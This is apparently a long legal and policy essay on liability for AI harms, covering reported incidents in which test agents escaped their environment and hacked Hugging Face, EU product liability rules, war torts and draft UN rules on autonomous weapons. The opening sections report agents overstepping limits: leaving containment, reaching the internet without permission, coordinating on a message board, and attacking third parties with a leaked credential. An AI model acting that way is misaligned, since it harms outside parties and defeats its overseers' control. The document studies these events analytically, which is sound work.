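American law has a fairly good way of choosing between the descriptions. It generally limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If a man hands a child a loaded gun and she drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, he is not liable for the toe on this principle, because the risk that made his act careless was that someone would be shot. Testing hacking agents in a leaky environment is careless because they might get out and hack somebody, so the principle favours the middle description. It also explains why the other two seem contrived, since the broad one includes harms unrelated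 to hacking and the narrow one adds details that would not have changed any precaution.

OpenAI's lawyers might object that one of those details did matter. METR found that the agents worked together to reach milestones that none could have reached alone. If the environment would have contained an agent acting alone, then the agents' cooperation was part of the danger, and OpenAI needed to foresee that too. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it depends on what its staff had seen by early July.

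There may also be no single right level of generality, because California's courts consider foreseeability more than once. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the state's supreme court explained that a judge deciding whether a duty exists considers a whole category of careless conduct and the kind of harm it tends to cause. The jury then considers foreseeability on the specific facts when it decides whether the defendant was careless and whether that carelessness was a legal cause of the injury. California could therefore easily establish foreseeability before the judge and still have to fight over it before the jury.

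### When a surprise stops being one

Under the old "one bite" rule, a dog's owner was liable for a bite if he already knew that the dog was dangerous. An earlier bite was the usual proof, but lunging at visitors could also be enough. The dog didn't need to have bitten the same person before. Each incident or near miss widened what the owner could foresee.

OpenAI's agents had shown warning signs several times before July 11, when the main attack on Hugging Face began. In May, a paper with co-authors from OpenAI described the same hacking test. An OpenAI model had obtained 210 of the hidden strings, but 90 of them did not count because it had exploited a different flaw from the assigned one. This result was a good reason to check whether the test environment could contain the agents. But the model had still attacked its assigned target, not another company's systems, so the blogger seldo goes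 too far in concluding, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that OpenAI itself had said this could happen.

Later signs were more specific. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Engineers repaired it and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

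OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight does make warnings look clearer than they were, and the people who saw these may also have seen many false alarms. But by the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents cooperate and leave the test environment, the two surprising parts of the incident. For agents whose task is to hack, going from internet access to hacking someone is not a large step. As at Minab, different people knew different things, and a well-run organisation would have put that knowledge together before restarting the tests.

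The other incidents are weaker evidence than the number 80 suggests, because it matters when each one happened and when OpenAI discovered it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed its records later, the incident doesn't show what the company knew in early July, though it may show what the company would have learned with better monitoring.

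Foreseeability is much easier to argue for harm after July. The state says that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent left its test environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the agent's training run continued for two more hours. By then the company could hardly say that it had not expected an escape, so the dispute would be over whether two hours was too long.

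Other developers also had notice. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits seek an injunction against five AI companies, lists many more incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Past break-ins make further break-ins foreseeable, but they do not obviously make a false police report foreseeable, unless the kind of harm is defined as broadly as "agents doing things nobody asked for".

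California also says that OpenAI itself has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. How much this proves depends on what OpenAI warned about. The danger that criminals might use AI to hack is different from the danger that agents might start hacking outsiders during a test.

A more general worry about using a developer's tests and warnings against it is that the most careful developers look hardest for danger and so create the most evidence. A company might decide that it is safer not to look. METR says it kept a similar concern in mind while drafting its report, that harsh treatment might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate.

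The law reduces this problem in two ways. A developer that ran no tests could still lose a negligence case if just one expert witness explained what ordinary tests would have revealed. And California's rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. Plaintiffs therefore can't use OpenAI's new safeguards in court quite as readily as outsiders can use them to judge whether the attack was preventable. But the rule doesn't protect earlier warnings, and many courts also let plaintiffs use a company's investigation of what went wrong.

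### Two proposals about foresight

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts examine how an AI system works and use this as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. The goals the system pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care that someone took. A diagram of causes would then help a court divide the blame among developers, companies that adapt or deploy the system, and users.

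The Hugging Face attack suits this proposal less well than the agents' written reasoning first suggests. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But it wrote this on July 11, in the middle of the attack, when no person was reading. The note doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI could have foreseen on July 7. At most, it shows that a person monitoring the agents' reasoning would have discovered the attack quickly.

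The agents' predictions were also unreliable, as their mistake about the scoring program shows. A machine can fail to predict something that every human expects. Uber's software in Tempe failed to predict in time that Elaine Herzberg would cross the car's path, although Uber had trained its drivers to expect pedestrians like her. If we judged Uber's foresight by the software's predictions, the crash would look unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang could answer that the software's poor safety features would count against Uber instead. That seems right, but then the case against Uber rests on the safety features, and the machine's predictions add little to it. The proposal is safest if a system's predictions can help show that people had access to a warning, but the absence of a prediction can't excuse them.

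The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor locate foresight in the whole system of people and machines. A systems theory of accidents looks at how the parts interact and who could keep them within safe limits, instead of searching for one broken part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains Fraser and Suzor's argument that it makes sense to hold people accountable only if they know about the risk and can control it. The paper adds that AI supply chains often separate this knowledge from control. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and those customers don't know how it tends to fail.

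OpenAI is an easy case for this test, because it built the models, chose the tasks, ran the environment and monitored the agents. The loss of PocketOS's database is a harder case, because the agent's maker, the cloud host and whoever configured the agent each controlled a different part. Hugging Face is harder still. It controlled the software whose flaws let the agents in, and security companies warn everyone about such flaws, but it did not know that OpenAI was running the evaluation.

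If responsibility requires both knowledge and control, a company might deliberately separate the two, for instance by hiring a contractor to run dangerous tests and asking for no details. There must therefore also be a duty to investigate risks and share the findings. Reed and colleagues move in this direction by suggesting that regulators assign responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated user still mainly responsible.

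Andrew Selbst thinks many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. This is plausible for particular errors but less convincing for kinds of error, since OpenAI's staff did not need to understand how a model worked to notice that its agents kept leaving the test environment. Strict liability would avoid the question of foresight.

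### Crimes that nobody intended

If 700 human hackers had done this, they would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. If they had been OpenAI's employees acting for its benefit, the company could have been guilty too, because American courts attribute employees' intentions to their employer. An AI agent has no intention that the law recognises, so courts have none to attribute to the company. Replacing employees with agents may therefore remove a criminal liability the company would otherwise have had.

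Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and crashed thousands of computers, and describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. But Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, deliberately released it to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay where they were. The difference matters because Morris's conviction, upheld on appeal in 1991, depended on his intent to access the computers, not on any intent to damage them.

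Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), who are defence lawyers, suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a very capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world might be reckless, and so might fall under a part of the act that mentions recklessness. But that part punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the break-in itself is not enough. The lawyers note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system does the intruding. A judge could therefore read the law more broadly, though its wording counts against that reading.

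The same problem affects a civil suit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought in September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the suit relies on a state law against intentionally accessing computers without permission. Adding up what different employees knew, as the court did with the Bank of New England, wouldn't help, because combining their knowledge can't produce an intention that none of them had.

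Legislators could create a new offence. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent then pursues by committing a crime. He proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers over public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability would close the gap in liability, but it would also mean convicting people who took every reasonable precaution, which criminal law normally avoids for serious offences.

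Endangerment, the offence to which Rafaela Vasquez pleaded guilty in Arizona, may be a better model. It punishes someone for recklessly creating a danger, so prosecutors don't need to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to get hurt. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that British law may lack a similar offence, and asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly, or even negligently, release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

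Even under such a law, a conviction for recklessness over the July attack would be uncertain. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 knew about the message board, but they may not have thought that outsiders were in danger, and the leaders who restarted it in July apparently knew less. Future cases may leave better evidence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to weaken any safeguard to first record the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved the decision. Such a record would help a company that took the risks seriously. But if it described the danger accurately and the precautions were plainly too weak, it would prove that someone knew about the danger.

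## Paying without proof of fault: EU product rules and the war torts proposal

A negligence claim over the attack on Hugging Face would depend partly on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. That knowledge would be irrelevant under strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a classic case that Britain's highest court decided in 1868, a mill owner named John Rylands had hired competent engineers to build a reservoir. He did not know about the old mine shafts under it, and the water burst through them and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The court made Rylands pay, on the principle that someone who collects a mass of water on his land does so at his own risk.

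A company can prepare for this kind of liability without foreseeing any particular accident. If one home robot in 50,000 injures someone each year, and the average injury costs €200,000, the expected cost is €4 per robot per year. The maker can add that to the price or buy insurance. But paying does not show that anybody behaved badly, just as Rylands was held liable without being at fault.

In 1993, however, the same court ruled for a tannery whose spilled solvent had seeped into a water company's borehole over a mile away. It held that even under the *Rylands* rule, a defendant pays only for a type of damage that people could have foreseen. The European Union's new product rules contain a similar exception.

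### What the directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

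Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, except for free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm" (quoted from the text printed shortly before signature). Recitals don't bind courts by themselves, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Matthias excused the maker of the adaptive lift because the lift had changed itself since leaving the factory, but under the directive that ability to change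 counts towards holding the maker liable.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so warnings give it little protection from liability either. Sparrow, by contrast, thought that programmers could pass responsibility to the army by admitting that their machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets.

The rules would also have changed how much the manufacturer owed in a case like Benavides v. Tesla, where the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the inattentive driver. The directive does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person when a third party's carelessness contributed to the injury along with the defect. A European court that found the car defective could make the manufacturer pay for the whole loss and leave it to recover what it could from the driver.

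But the directive compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. PocketOS would get nothing for its deleted database, and neither would the Air Canada passenger, who lost only money.

### A robot in the hall

Suppose Anna, who lives in Hamburg, buys a home robot in 2027 that fetches and carries things and learns its way around her flat. In 2029 the maker sends out an update that lets it learn faster routes. Over the next six weeks the robot learns that the hall is nearly always empty at night, so it speeds up there. One night Anna gets up in the dark, the robot runs into her, and she breaks her hip.

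Anna can claim because she is a private person with a physical injury and the robot went on sale after the new rules took effect. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. She has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to sue.

She starts with her hospital records, the date of the update and the robot's map of its own movements. If these make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over its test results and update records. Germany has gone further than the directive requires. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from outsiders, such as the company that supplied the navigation software. They can have an expert examine source code and training data without showing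 them to the other side, at least at first. If the maker disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

If the maker obeys, Anna may receive thousands of pages that she can't interpret. Another presumption helps when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even which of its features make the case so hard. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes this presumption easier to use there.

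Anna may not need it, because a court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, and a robot that charges at its owner in her own hall looks fairly similar. Once she has established the defect, the court will presume that it caused her broken hip, because collisions typically cause such injuries. The maker can try to rebut either presumption with evidence.

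The manufacturer's most natural defence is that the robot was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous only through what it learned in Anna's flat. Matthias makes almost the same argument about the lift. The directive normally excuses a manufacturer if the defect arose after sale, but not if it came from software within the manufacturer's control. According to the recitals, which specifically mention machine-learning algorithms, a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps that control. So it must argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect.

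### The undiscoverable defect

A manufacturer escapes liability under the development risk defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the robot's maker proves this, Anna gets nothing under the directive, although the robot was defective and broke her hip. She could still sue for negligence, but she would struggle to show that the company was careless about a danger nobody could have found.

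The defence is narrower than it sounds because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. If researchers had published a paper in 2026 about robots that learn to speed up in empty rooms, the defence would fail even if nobody at the company had read it. The manufacturer's reasons for not reading it would be irrelevant, whereas Holly Smith's doctor, who had not read the article about oxygen and premature babies, might be excused if he had a good reason.

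More testing can also make an unknown fault discoverable. If the robot develops its habit in one home in 20,000, a maker that simulates 10,000 homes has a 39% chance of seeing the problem at least once, while a maker that simulates 100,000 has a better than 99% chance. The directive refers to the state of knowledge, not the cost of using it, so a company that could have found the fault with a bigger simulation would probably lose.

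The relevant article also leaves some doubt about which date counts, because it refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. The matching recital refers only to the period of control. If courts follow the recital, complaints from other owners in the weeks after the update would count against Anna's maker.

The hardest question is how to describe the defect, and it resembles the dispute over what kind of harm OpenAI should have foreseen. Two courts answered it differently under the 1985 rules. In 1999 an Amsterdam court excused a blood supplier after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion, because no test at the time could have detected the virus in that donation. In 2001 an English judge refused to excuse suppliers whose blood had given patients hepatitis C. The suppliers could not tell which bags carried the virus, but they knew that some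 did, and the judge treated that knowledge as enough to defeat the defence. The Dutch court had required that the supplier be able to identify the infected bag.

Even if the English approach is right, makers of learning machines may not lose the defence merely because everyone knows that such machines sometimes learn dangerous habits. Eversheds Sutherland describes the test as specific to the product and the defect in question, and "it might learn something bad" hardly describes a defect. The defect in Anna's robot is better described as the lack of a speed limit in the dark. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's remedy for the lift, a maximum wait, treats the problem in the same way. A maker that can't predict what a robot will learn can still predict that a fast, heavy robot might hit someone, and can limit its speed whatever it learns. On this description, the defect was easy to discover. The defence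 would help mainly with dangers that nobody knew how to guard against even in general terms, which seem rare in a household.

Governments can narrow the defence further by keeping existing national rules that exclude it, or by introducing new exclusions for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them. Hungary, for example, limits the defence for pharmaceuticals. A government that wanted to protect people like Anna could do the same for robots that learn in the home.

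### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

On 3 November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law. Another 12 states had begun, and 13 had made no significant progress. The count seems to miss Germany's act, which was published on 27 October. Ireland's government has said it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

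If her country were late in passing the new law, someone in Anna's position could be hurt, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. She would have to persuade a judge to read the old law in line with the directive, or sue her government for the delay.

Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

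In September 2022 the European Commission published a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the harm, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. In May 2025 a parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it that October because it saw no prospect of agreement, and said it would consider whether to try again, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

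The withdrawal matters most for claims against people who use AI systems, since the product rules target those who make and sell them. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. If a care home now puts Anna's robot in its corridors and the robot injures a resident, the resident can sue the maker under the new rules but must sue the home under ordinary national law, which often requires fault.

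### Why these rules rarely help in war

The directive has no exception for weapons, but it covers only defective products supplied on the EU market. The Russian drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia was never on that market, and the missiles that hit the school in Minab apparently worked as their makers intended.

State immunity, which is likely to obstruct Iran's European lawsuits over Minab, applies even to the worst crimes. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts, although nobody disputed that the crimes had happened. In American courts, the US government can rely on the combat exception, which excludes claims arising from combat in wartime.

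Courts have extended some of this protection to manufacturers. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not get out of his crashed helicopter. It held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A contractor therefore does not lose this defence because it failed to foresee a danger.

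In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims, partly because the combat exception reflects the idea that forces owe no duty of care to those they attack in an authorised action. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability, under a settlement with Iran rather than through any right the families held themselves.

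### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposed that states should pay for certain wrongs by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. Crootof concentrated on the "hard case", in which a weapon seriously violates international humanitarian law but no person acted intentionally or recklessly.

The most common proposal for such cases is to punish commanders for negligence. Crootof is uncomfortable with this, and quotes the law professor John Coffee's view that tort law "prices" behaviour while criminal law "prohibits" it. Negligence involves comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which makes sense for an activity that society wants to continue at a reasonable level of risk. It fits badly with war crimes, which society wants to prevent altogether. Negligence would also force judges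 to decide what a commander should have expected. If one robot attacks civilians, it is unclear whether commanders are then on notice about every robot of the same model. If the state pays regardless of what its commanders expected, judges don't need to settle that question to award compensation.

Crootof (2022) later widened the proposal in *War Torts*, arguing that states should pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in armed conflict. States already owe reparations for violations, but nobody owes anything for a lawful attack that unintentionally kills civilians. Under the wider scheme, the families in Zaporizhzhia would not have to prove that the petrol station was a civilian object or that the drone chose its own target, and the families in Minab would not have to prove what any planner knew. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) works through the details, including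 which harms qualify, what counts as causing them and which defences states could raise. She prefers a permanent system to one-off bodies such as a claims commission for Ukraine, which can help only the victims of one conflict.

One objection is that compensation could seem to permit the harm, so a rich state might decide that it can afford to bomb a crowded district. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, as civil and criminal law do within a country, so paying would not protect anyone from prosecution. That answer works in principle, but officers of powerful states rarely face prosecution in practice, so compensation might be the only consequence for those states.

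Having to pay damages may also deter armies less than she hopes. When a company pays, its owners lose money, but when an army pays, the money comes from taxpayers and not from the commander who chose the target. Payments would deter more if they came out of the budget of the unit or service that caused the harm, though a commander with a budget to protect might then dispute every claim.

A strict rule also treats attackers and defenders alike. If a Ukrainian interceptor brings down a Russian drone and the wreckage kills someone in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine caused the death in one sense, but making Ukraine pay would seem unfair. The rule could shift the cost to the aggressor, but states would then argue about who started the war, the kind of dispute a no-fault scheme is meant to avoid. Human shields raise a similar problem, since an army that hides among civilians would increase the compensation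 its enemy owes.

The largest obstacle is consent, because the states that would pay most have the least reason to sign a treaty, and without one the families would face the same immunity as before. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) suggests a plan that a state could adopt alone to compensate any civilian harmed by its military operations. The model is an American law that has provided compensation for eighty years to civilian contractors injured or killed by war. The paper estimates that the wars waged by the United States and its allies since 2001 have directly killed more than 400,000 civilians. At $100,000 each, compensation would be $40 billion, or about $2 billion a year over two decades. The real bill could be lower, because other forces killed many of these people, or higher, because the figure excludes the injured. Either way it seems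 affordable for the United States, so the obstacle there is political will more than money.

### Harm too large to pay for

Some harms would cost more than any company could pay. If an AI system caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe, its developer would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing, even if courts still functioned. A developer that knows this has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

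In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts add punitive damages when a system does a small harm that could easily have been part of something much worse. These damages would cover the risk of the catastrophe that was avoided. They would be largest where precautions against the small harm would also have reduced that risk.

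Suppose a weakness in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the system's developer could pay at most $100 billion. The other $900 billion would go unpaid, so the developer imposes an expected cost of $90 million a year that no court could collect afterwards. Suppose also that the same weakness causes a near miss every two years on average, each doing $1 million of damage. To charge the developer the missing $90 million a year, courts would have to add $180 million to the damages for each near miss.

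This could lead the developer to buy, for example, a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves both risks. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer expects to pay about $10.5 million a year, mostly for its 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, so the safeguard saves it only about $5 million. With Weil's extra damages, the safeguard saves it about $50 million and is well worth buying.

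The proposal's weakness is its reliance on the 1 in 10,000 estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the extra award should be $1.8 billion, and if it is 1 in 100,000, it should be $18 million. Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, and expert witnesses would disagree by much more than a factor of ten. So the proposal removes the need to foresee a particular harm but depends heavily on predicting how often such harms occur, where rates are hardest to estimate. Weil could fairly reply that courts now in effect count the uncollectable part as zero, which is surely worse than a cautious guess.

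American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require something like malice or recklessness, so Weil's proposal would need that rule to change. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 180 times as large. The Court has ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, so it is doubtful that juries could use them to punish a defendant for endangering people who were never injured. Legislators could create a separate charge for near misses, perhaps payable to the state, which would also avoid giving one claimant $180 million.

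Liability for a near miss also depends on someone discovering it, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. If each such incident could cost $180 million, developers would have a strong reason not to disclose those that victims had missed. The proposal therefore needs a duty to report near misses, with penalties large enough to deter developers from hiding them. It also needs compulsory insurance, which Weil supports, because an award of this size could bankrupt a small developer.

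### Fewer victims, and nobody who wronged them

Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 60 of them through carelessness, and that self-driving cars would kill 20, none through anyone's fault. The cars would save 80 lives a year, but the families of the 20 could not point to anyone who had wronged them, as 60 families could before.

It would be perverse to keep the human drivers, and so allow more harm, just to have more of it redressed. Redress matters because people have a claim not to be harmed in the first place. Sparrow's premise about responsibility similarly implied that five massacres with culprits were better than one with no culprit.

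But the 20 include people who would not have been among the original 100, because software makes different mistakes from people. A cyclist who would have been safe among human drivers may die because the cars misread her unusual bicycle. Her family can accept that the cars save lives overall and still point out that she bore a new risk for others' benefit. That is a good reason to compensate them, even if nobody did anything wrong.

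The development risk defence denies such families their claim when the fault was undiscoverable. The directive partly makes up for this by allowing states to set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody is liable, preferably without public money. A&O Shearman reports that Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine whether product liability claims need further protection, such as a privately funded compensation fund. The United States has run a similar scheme for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. Compensation of €2 million for each of the 20 deaths would cost €100 per car per year if the city had 400,000 self-driving cars. A flat charge would give manufacturers no reason to improve, so the charge should depend on each manufacturer's safety record.

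Even a generous fund can't give the cyclist's family someone to blame, and that loss should carry some weight when the cars' safety advantage is small or doubtful. If the manufacturer says its cars would kill 99 people instead of 100, a city could reasonably wait for better evidence. An army's claim that its autonomous weapon will spare civilians deserves at least as much caution, because the people at risk usually have no fund to compensate them and no vote on whether to take that risk.

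## The draft UN rule against weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated

A war torts scheme would pay people after a weapon had harmed them. Another approach is to forbid armies to use a weapon if they can't tell what it will do. Using the weapon is then a wrong in itself, whether or not it hurts anyone, so nobody needs to find a culprit for a harm that no one foresaw.

Weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated are older than computers. In 1944 and 1945, Japan released more than 9,000 balloons with bombs attached, relying on the wind to carry them across the Pacific to North America. The only people known to have been killed were a pregnant woman and five children on an outing in Oregon. The launch crews did not foresee those deaths, but releasing the balloons was wrong because the crews could not choose which city they would hit, let alone a specific target.

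Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has worked on a similar rule for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group's job was to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

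### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). The word "limited" echoes the Protocol. Existing law arguably already implies the apparently new requirement that effects can be anticipated, because attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm, and they can't form an expectation if they have no idea what a weapon will do.

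The draft still contained the clause in August 2026, when the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. By then the draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of September 4, without either provision.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the ICRC said that the ban on unpredictable weapons had received broad support but "was not retained in the final text". Brazil complained that the report failed to recognise a prohibition that follows from existing law. It also said that every earlier draft had referred to reliability and predictability, though the December draft contains neither word.

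The report still contains a definition of autonomous weapons, a statement that obeying the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames the cuts on certain states, including Russia and the United States. It notes that the report also no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons.

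The cuts had little legal effect. The report is not binding, and Panama pointed out that it can't weaken existing obligations. An army that released balloon bombs would still break the Protocol. But states lost an agreed statement that existing law requires users of autonomous weapons to anticipate their effects. Such a statement would have been useful to a lawyer advising a commander or a judge trying a commander.

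Diplomats deleted the rule even though many of them considered it law already. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained a similar deletion on September 3, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph that included limits on making and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons, because he could find no acceptable verb for it. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing duties sound optional.

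### Sending a drone out for an hour

The December draft also listed measures states should take to keep a weapon's effects predictable. Suppose an army wants to send a drone with four small missiles to hunt enemy vehicles over 20 square kilometres of farmland for one hour.

| Limit in the December draft | Setting for this drone | Source of unpredictability it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Tanks, not "vehicles" | How the software will classify what it sees |
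| Area | 20 square kilometres of farmland | Surroundings that differ from those in the tests |
| Duration | One hour | Changes in the surroundings after launch |
| Number of engagements | One, unless a person approves more | A single fault that causes several attacks |
| No significant change to the mission by the machine | It cannot add trucks to its targets | Drift away from the version that people tested |
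| Deactivation | An operator can call it off, and it shuts itself down after an hour | Events that nobody expected at launch |

Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank, the errors are independent, and ten civilian vehicles cross the area each hour. If no real tank appears, the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle within one hour is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Over eight hours, the chance would be about 55%. On the edge of a town where 600 vehicles pass in an hour, it would be above 99% in that hour. The commander can therefore change the danger greatly with the same software, and without understanding it any better, by choosing where and for how long the drone operates.

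The cap on engagements works differently, because it limits how many attacks the drone can make but doesn't help anyone predict them. Near the town, the drone would almost certainly attack one civilian vehicle with the cap and would probably fire all four missiles without it. The cap therefore limits the harm even from faults that nobody imagined. It would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia, where a single drone hit an apartment building on the way to its target.

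Time limits for unattended weapons date back at least to 1907, when a Hague convention required drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, adds controls on the environment to controls on the weapon. In this case, the army might close the road or warn the farmers to stay at home, though a warning could alert the enemy.

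The limits have gaps. An operator can't call off a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, so the automatic shutdown matters more than the link. The rule on self-modification covers "mission parameters", which presumably include the area and the types of target. A drone that kept "tanks" as its target but gradually changed how it identifies them might comply with the rule and still become more dangerous. None of the limits deals fully with an enemy who deceives the software, for instance by making a school bus look like a tank.

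The September report is weaker here too. France and Norway said it lacks the limit on machines changing their own mission parameters. The ICRC said it mostly restates general rules of law instead of giving developers and users specific operational guidance.

### How much foresight is enough?

The draft does not define "anticipated". On the strictest reading, a user would have to know exactly what the weapon will hit. This would ban nearly all autonomous weapons, because the draft defines them by their ability to select targets on their own. The limits on area and duration would then apply to almost nothing, so the drafters can hardly have meant this.

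Knowing the intended type of target is not enough to anticipate a weapon's effects. A commander who knows only that the software is meant to attack tanks is in the same position as the balloon crews, who knew the purpose of their bombs but not their effects.

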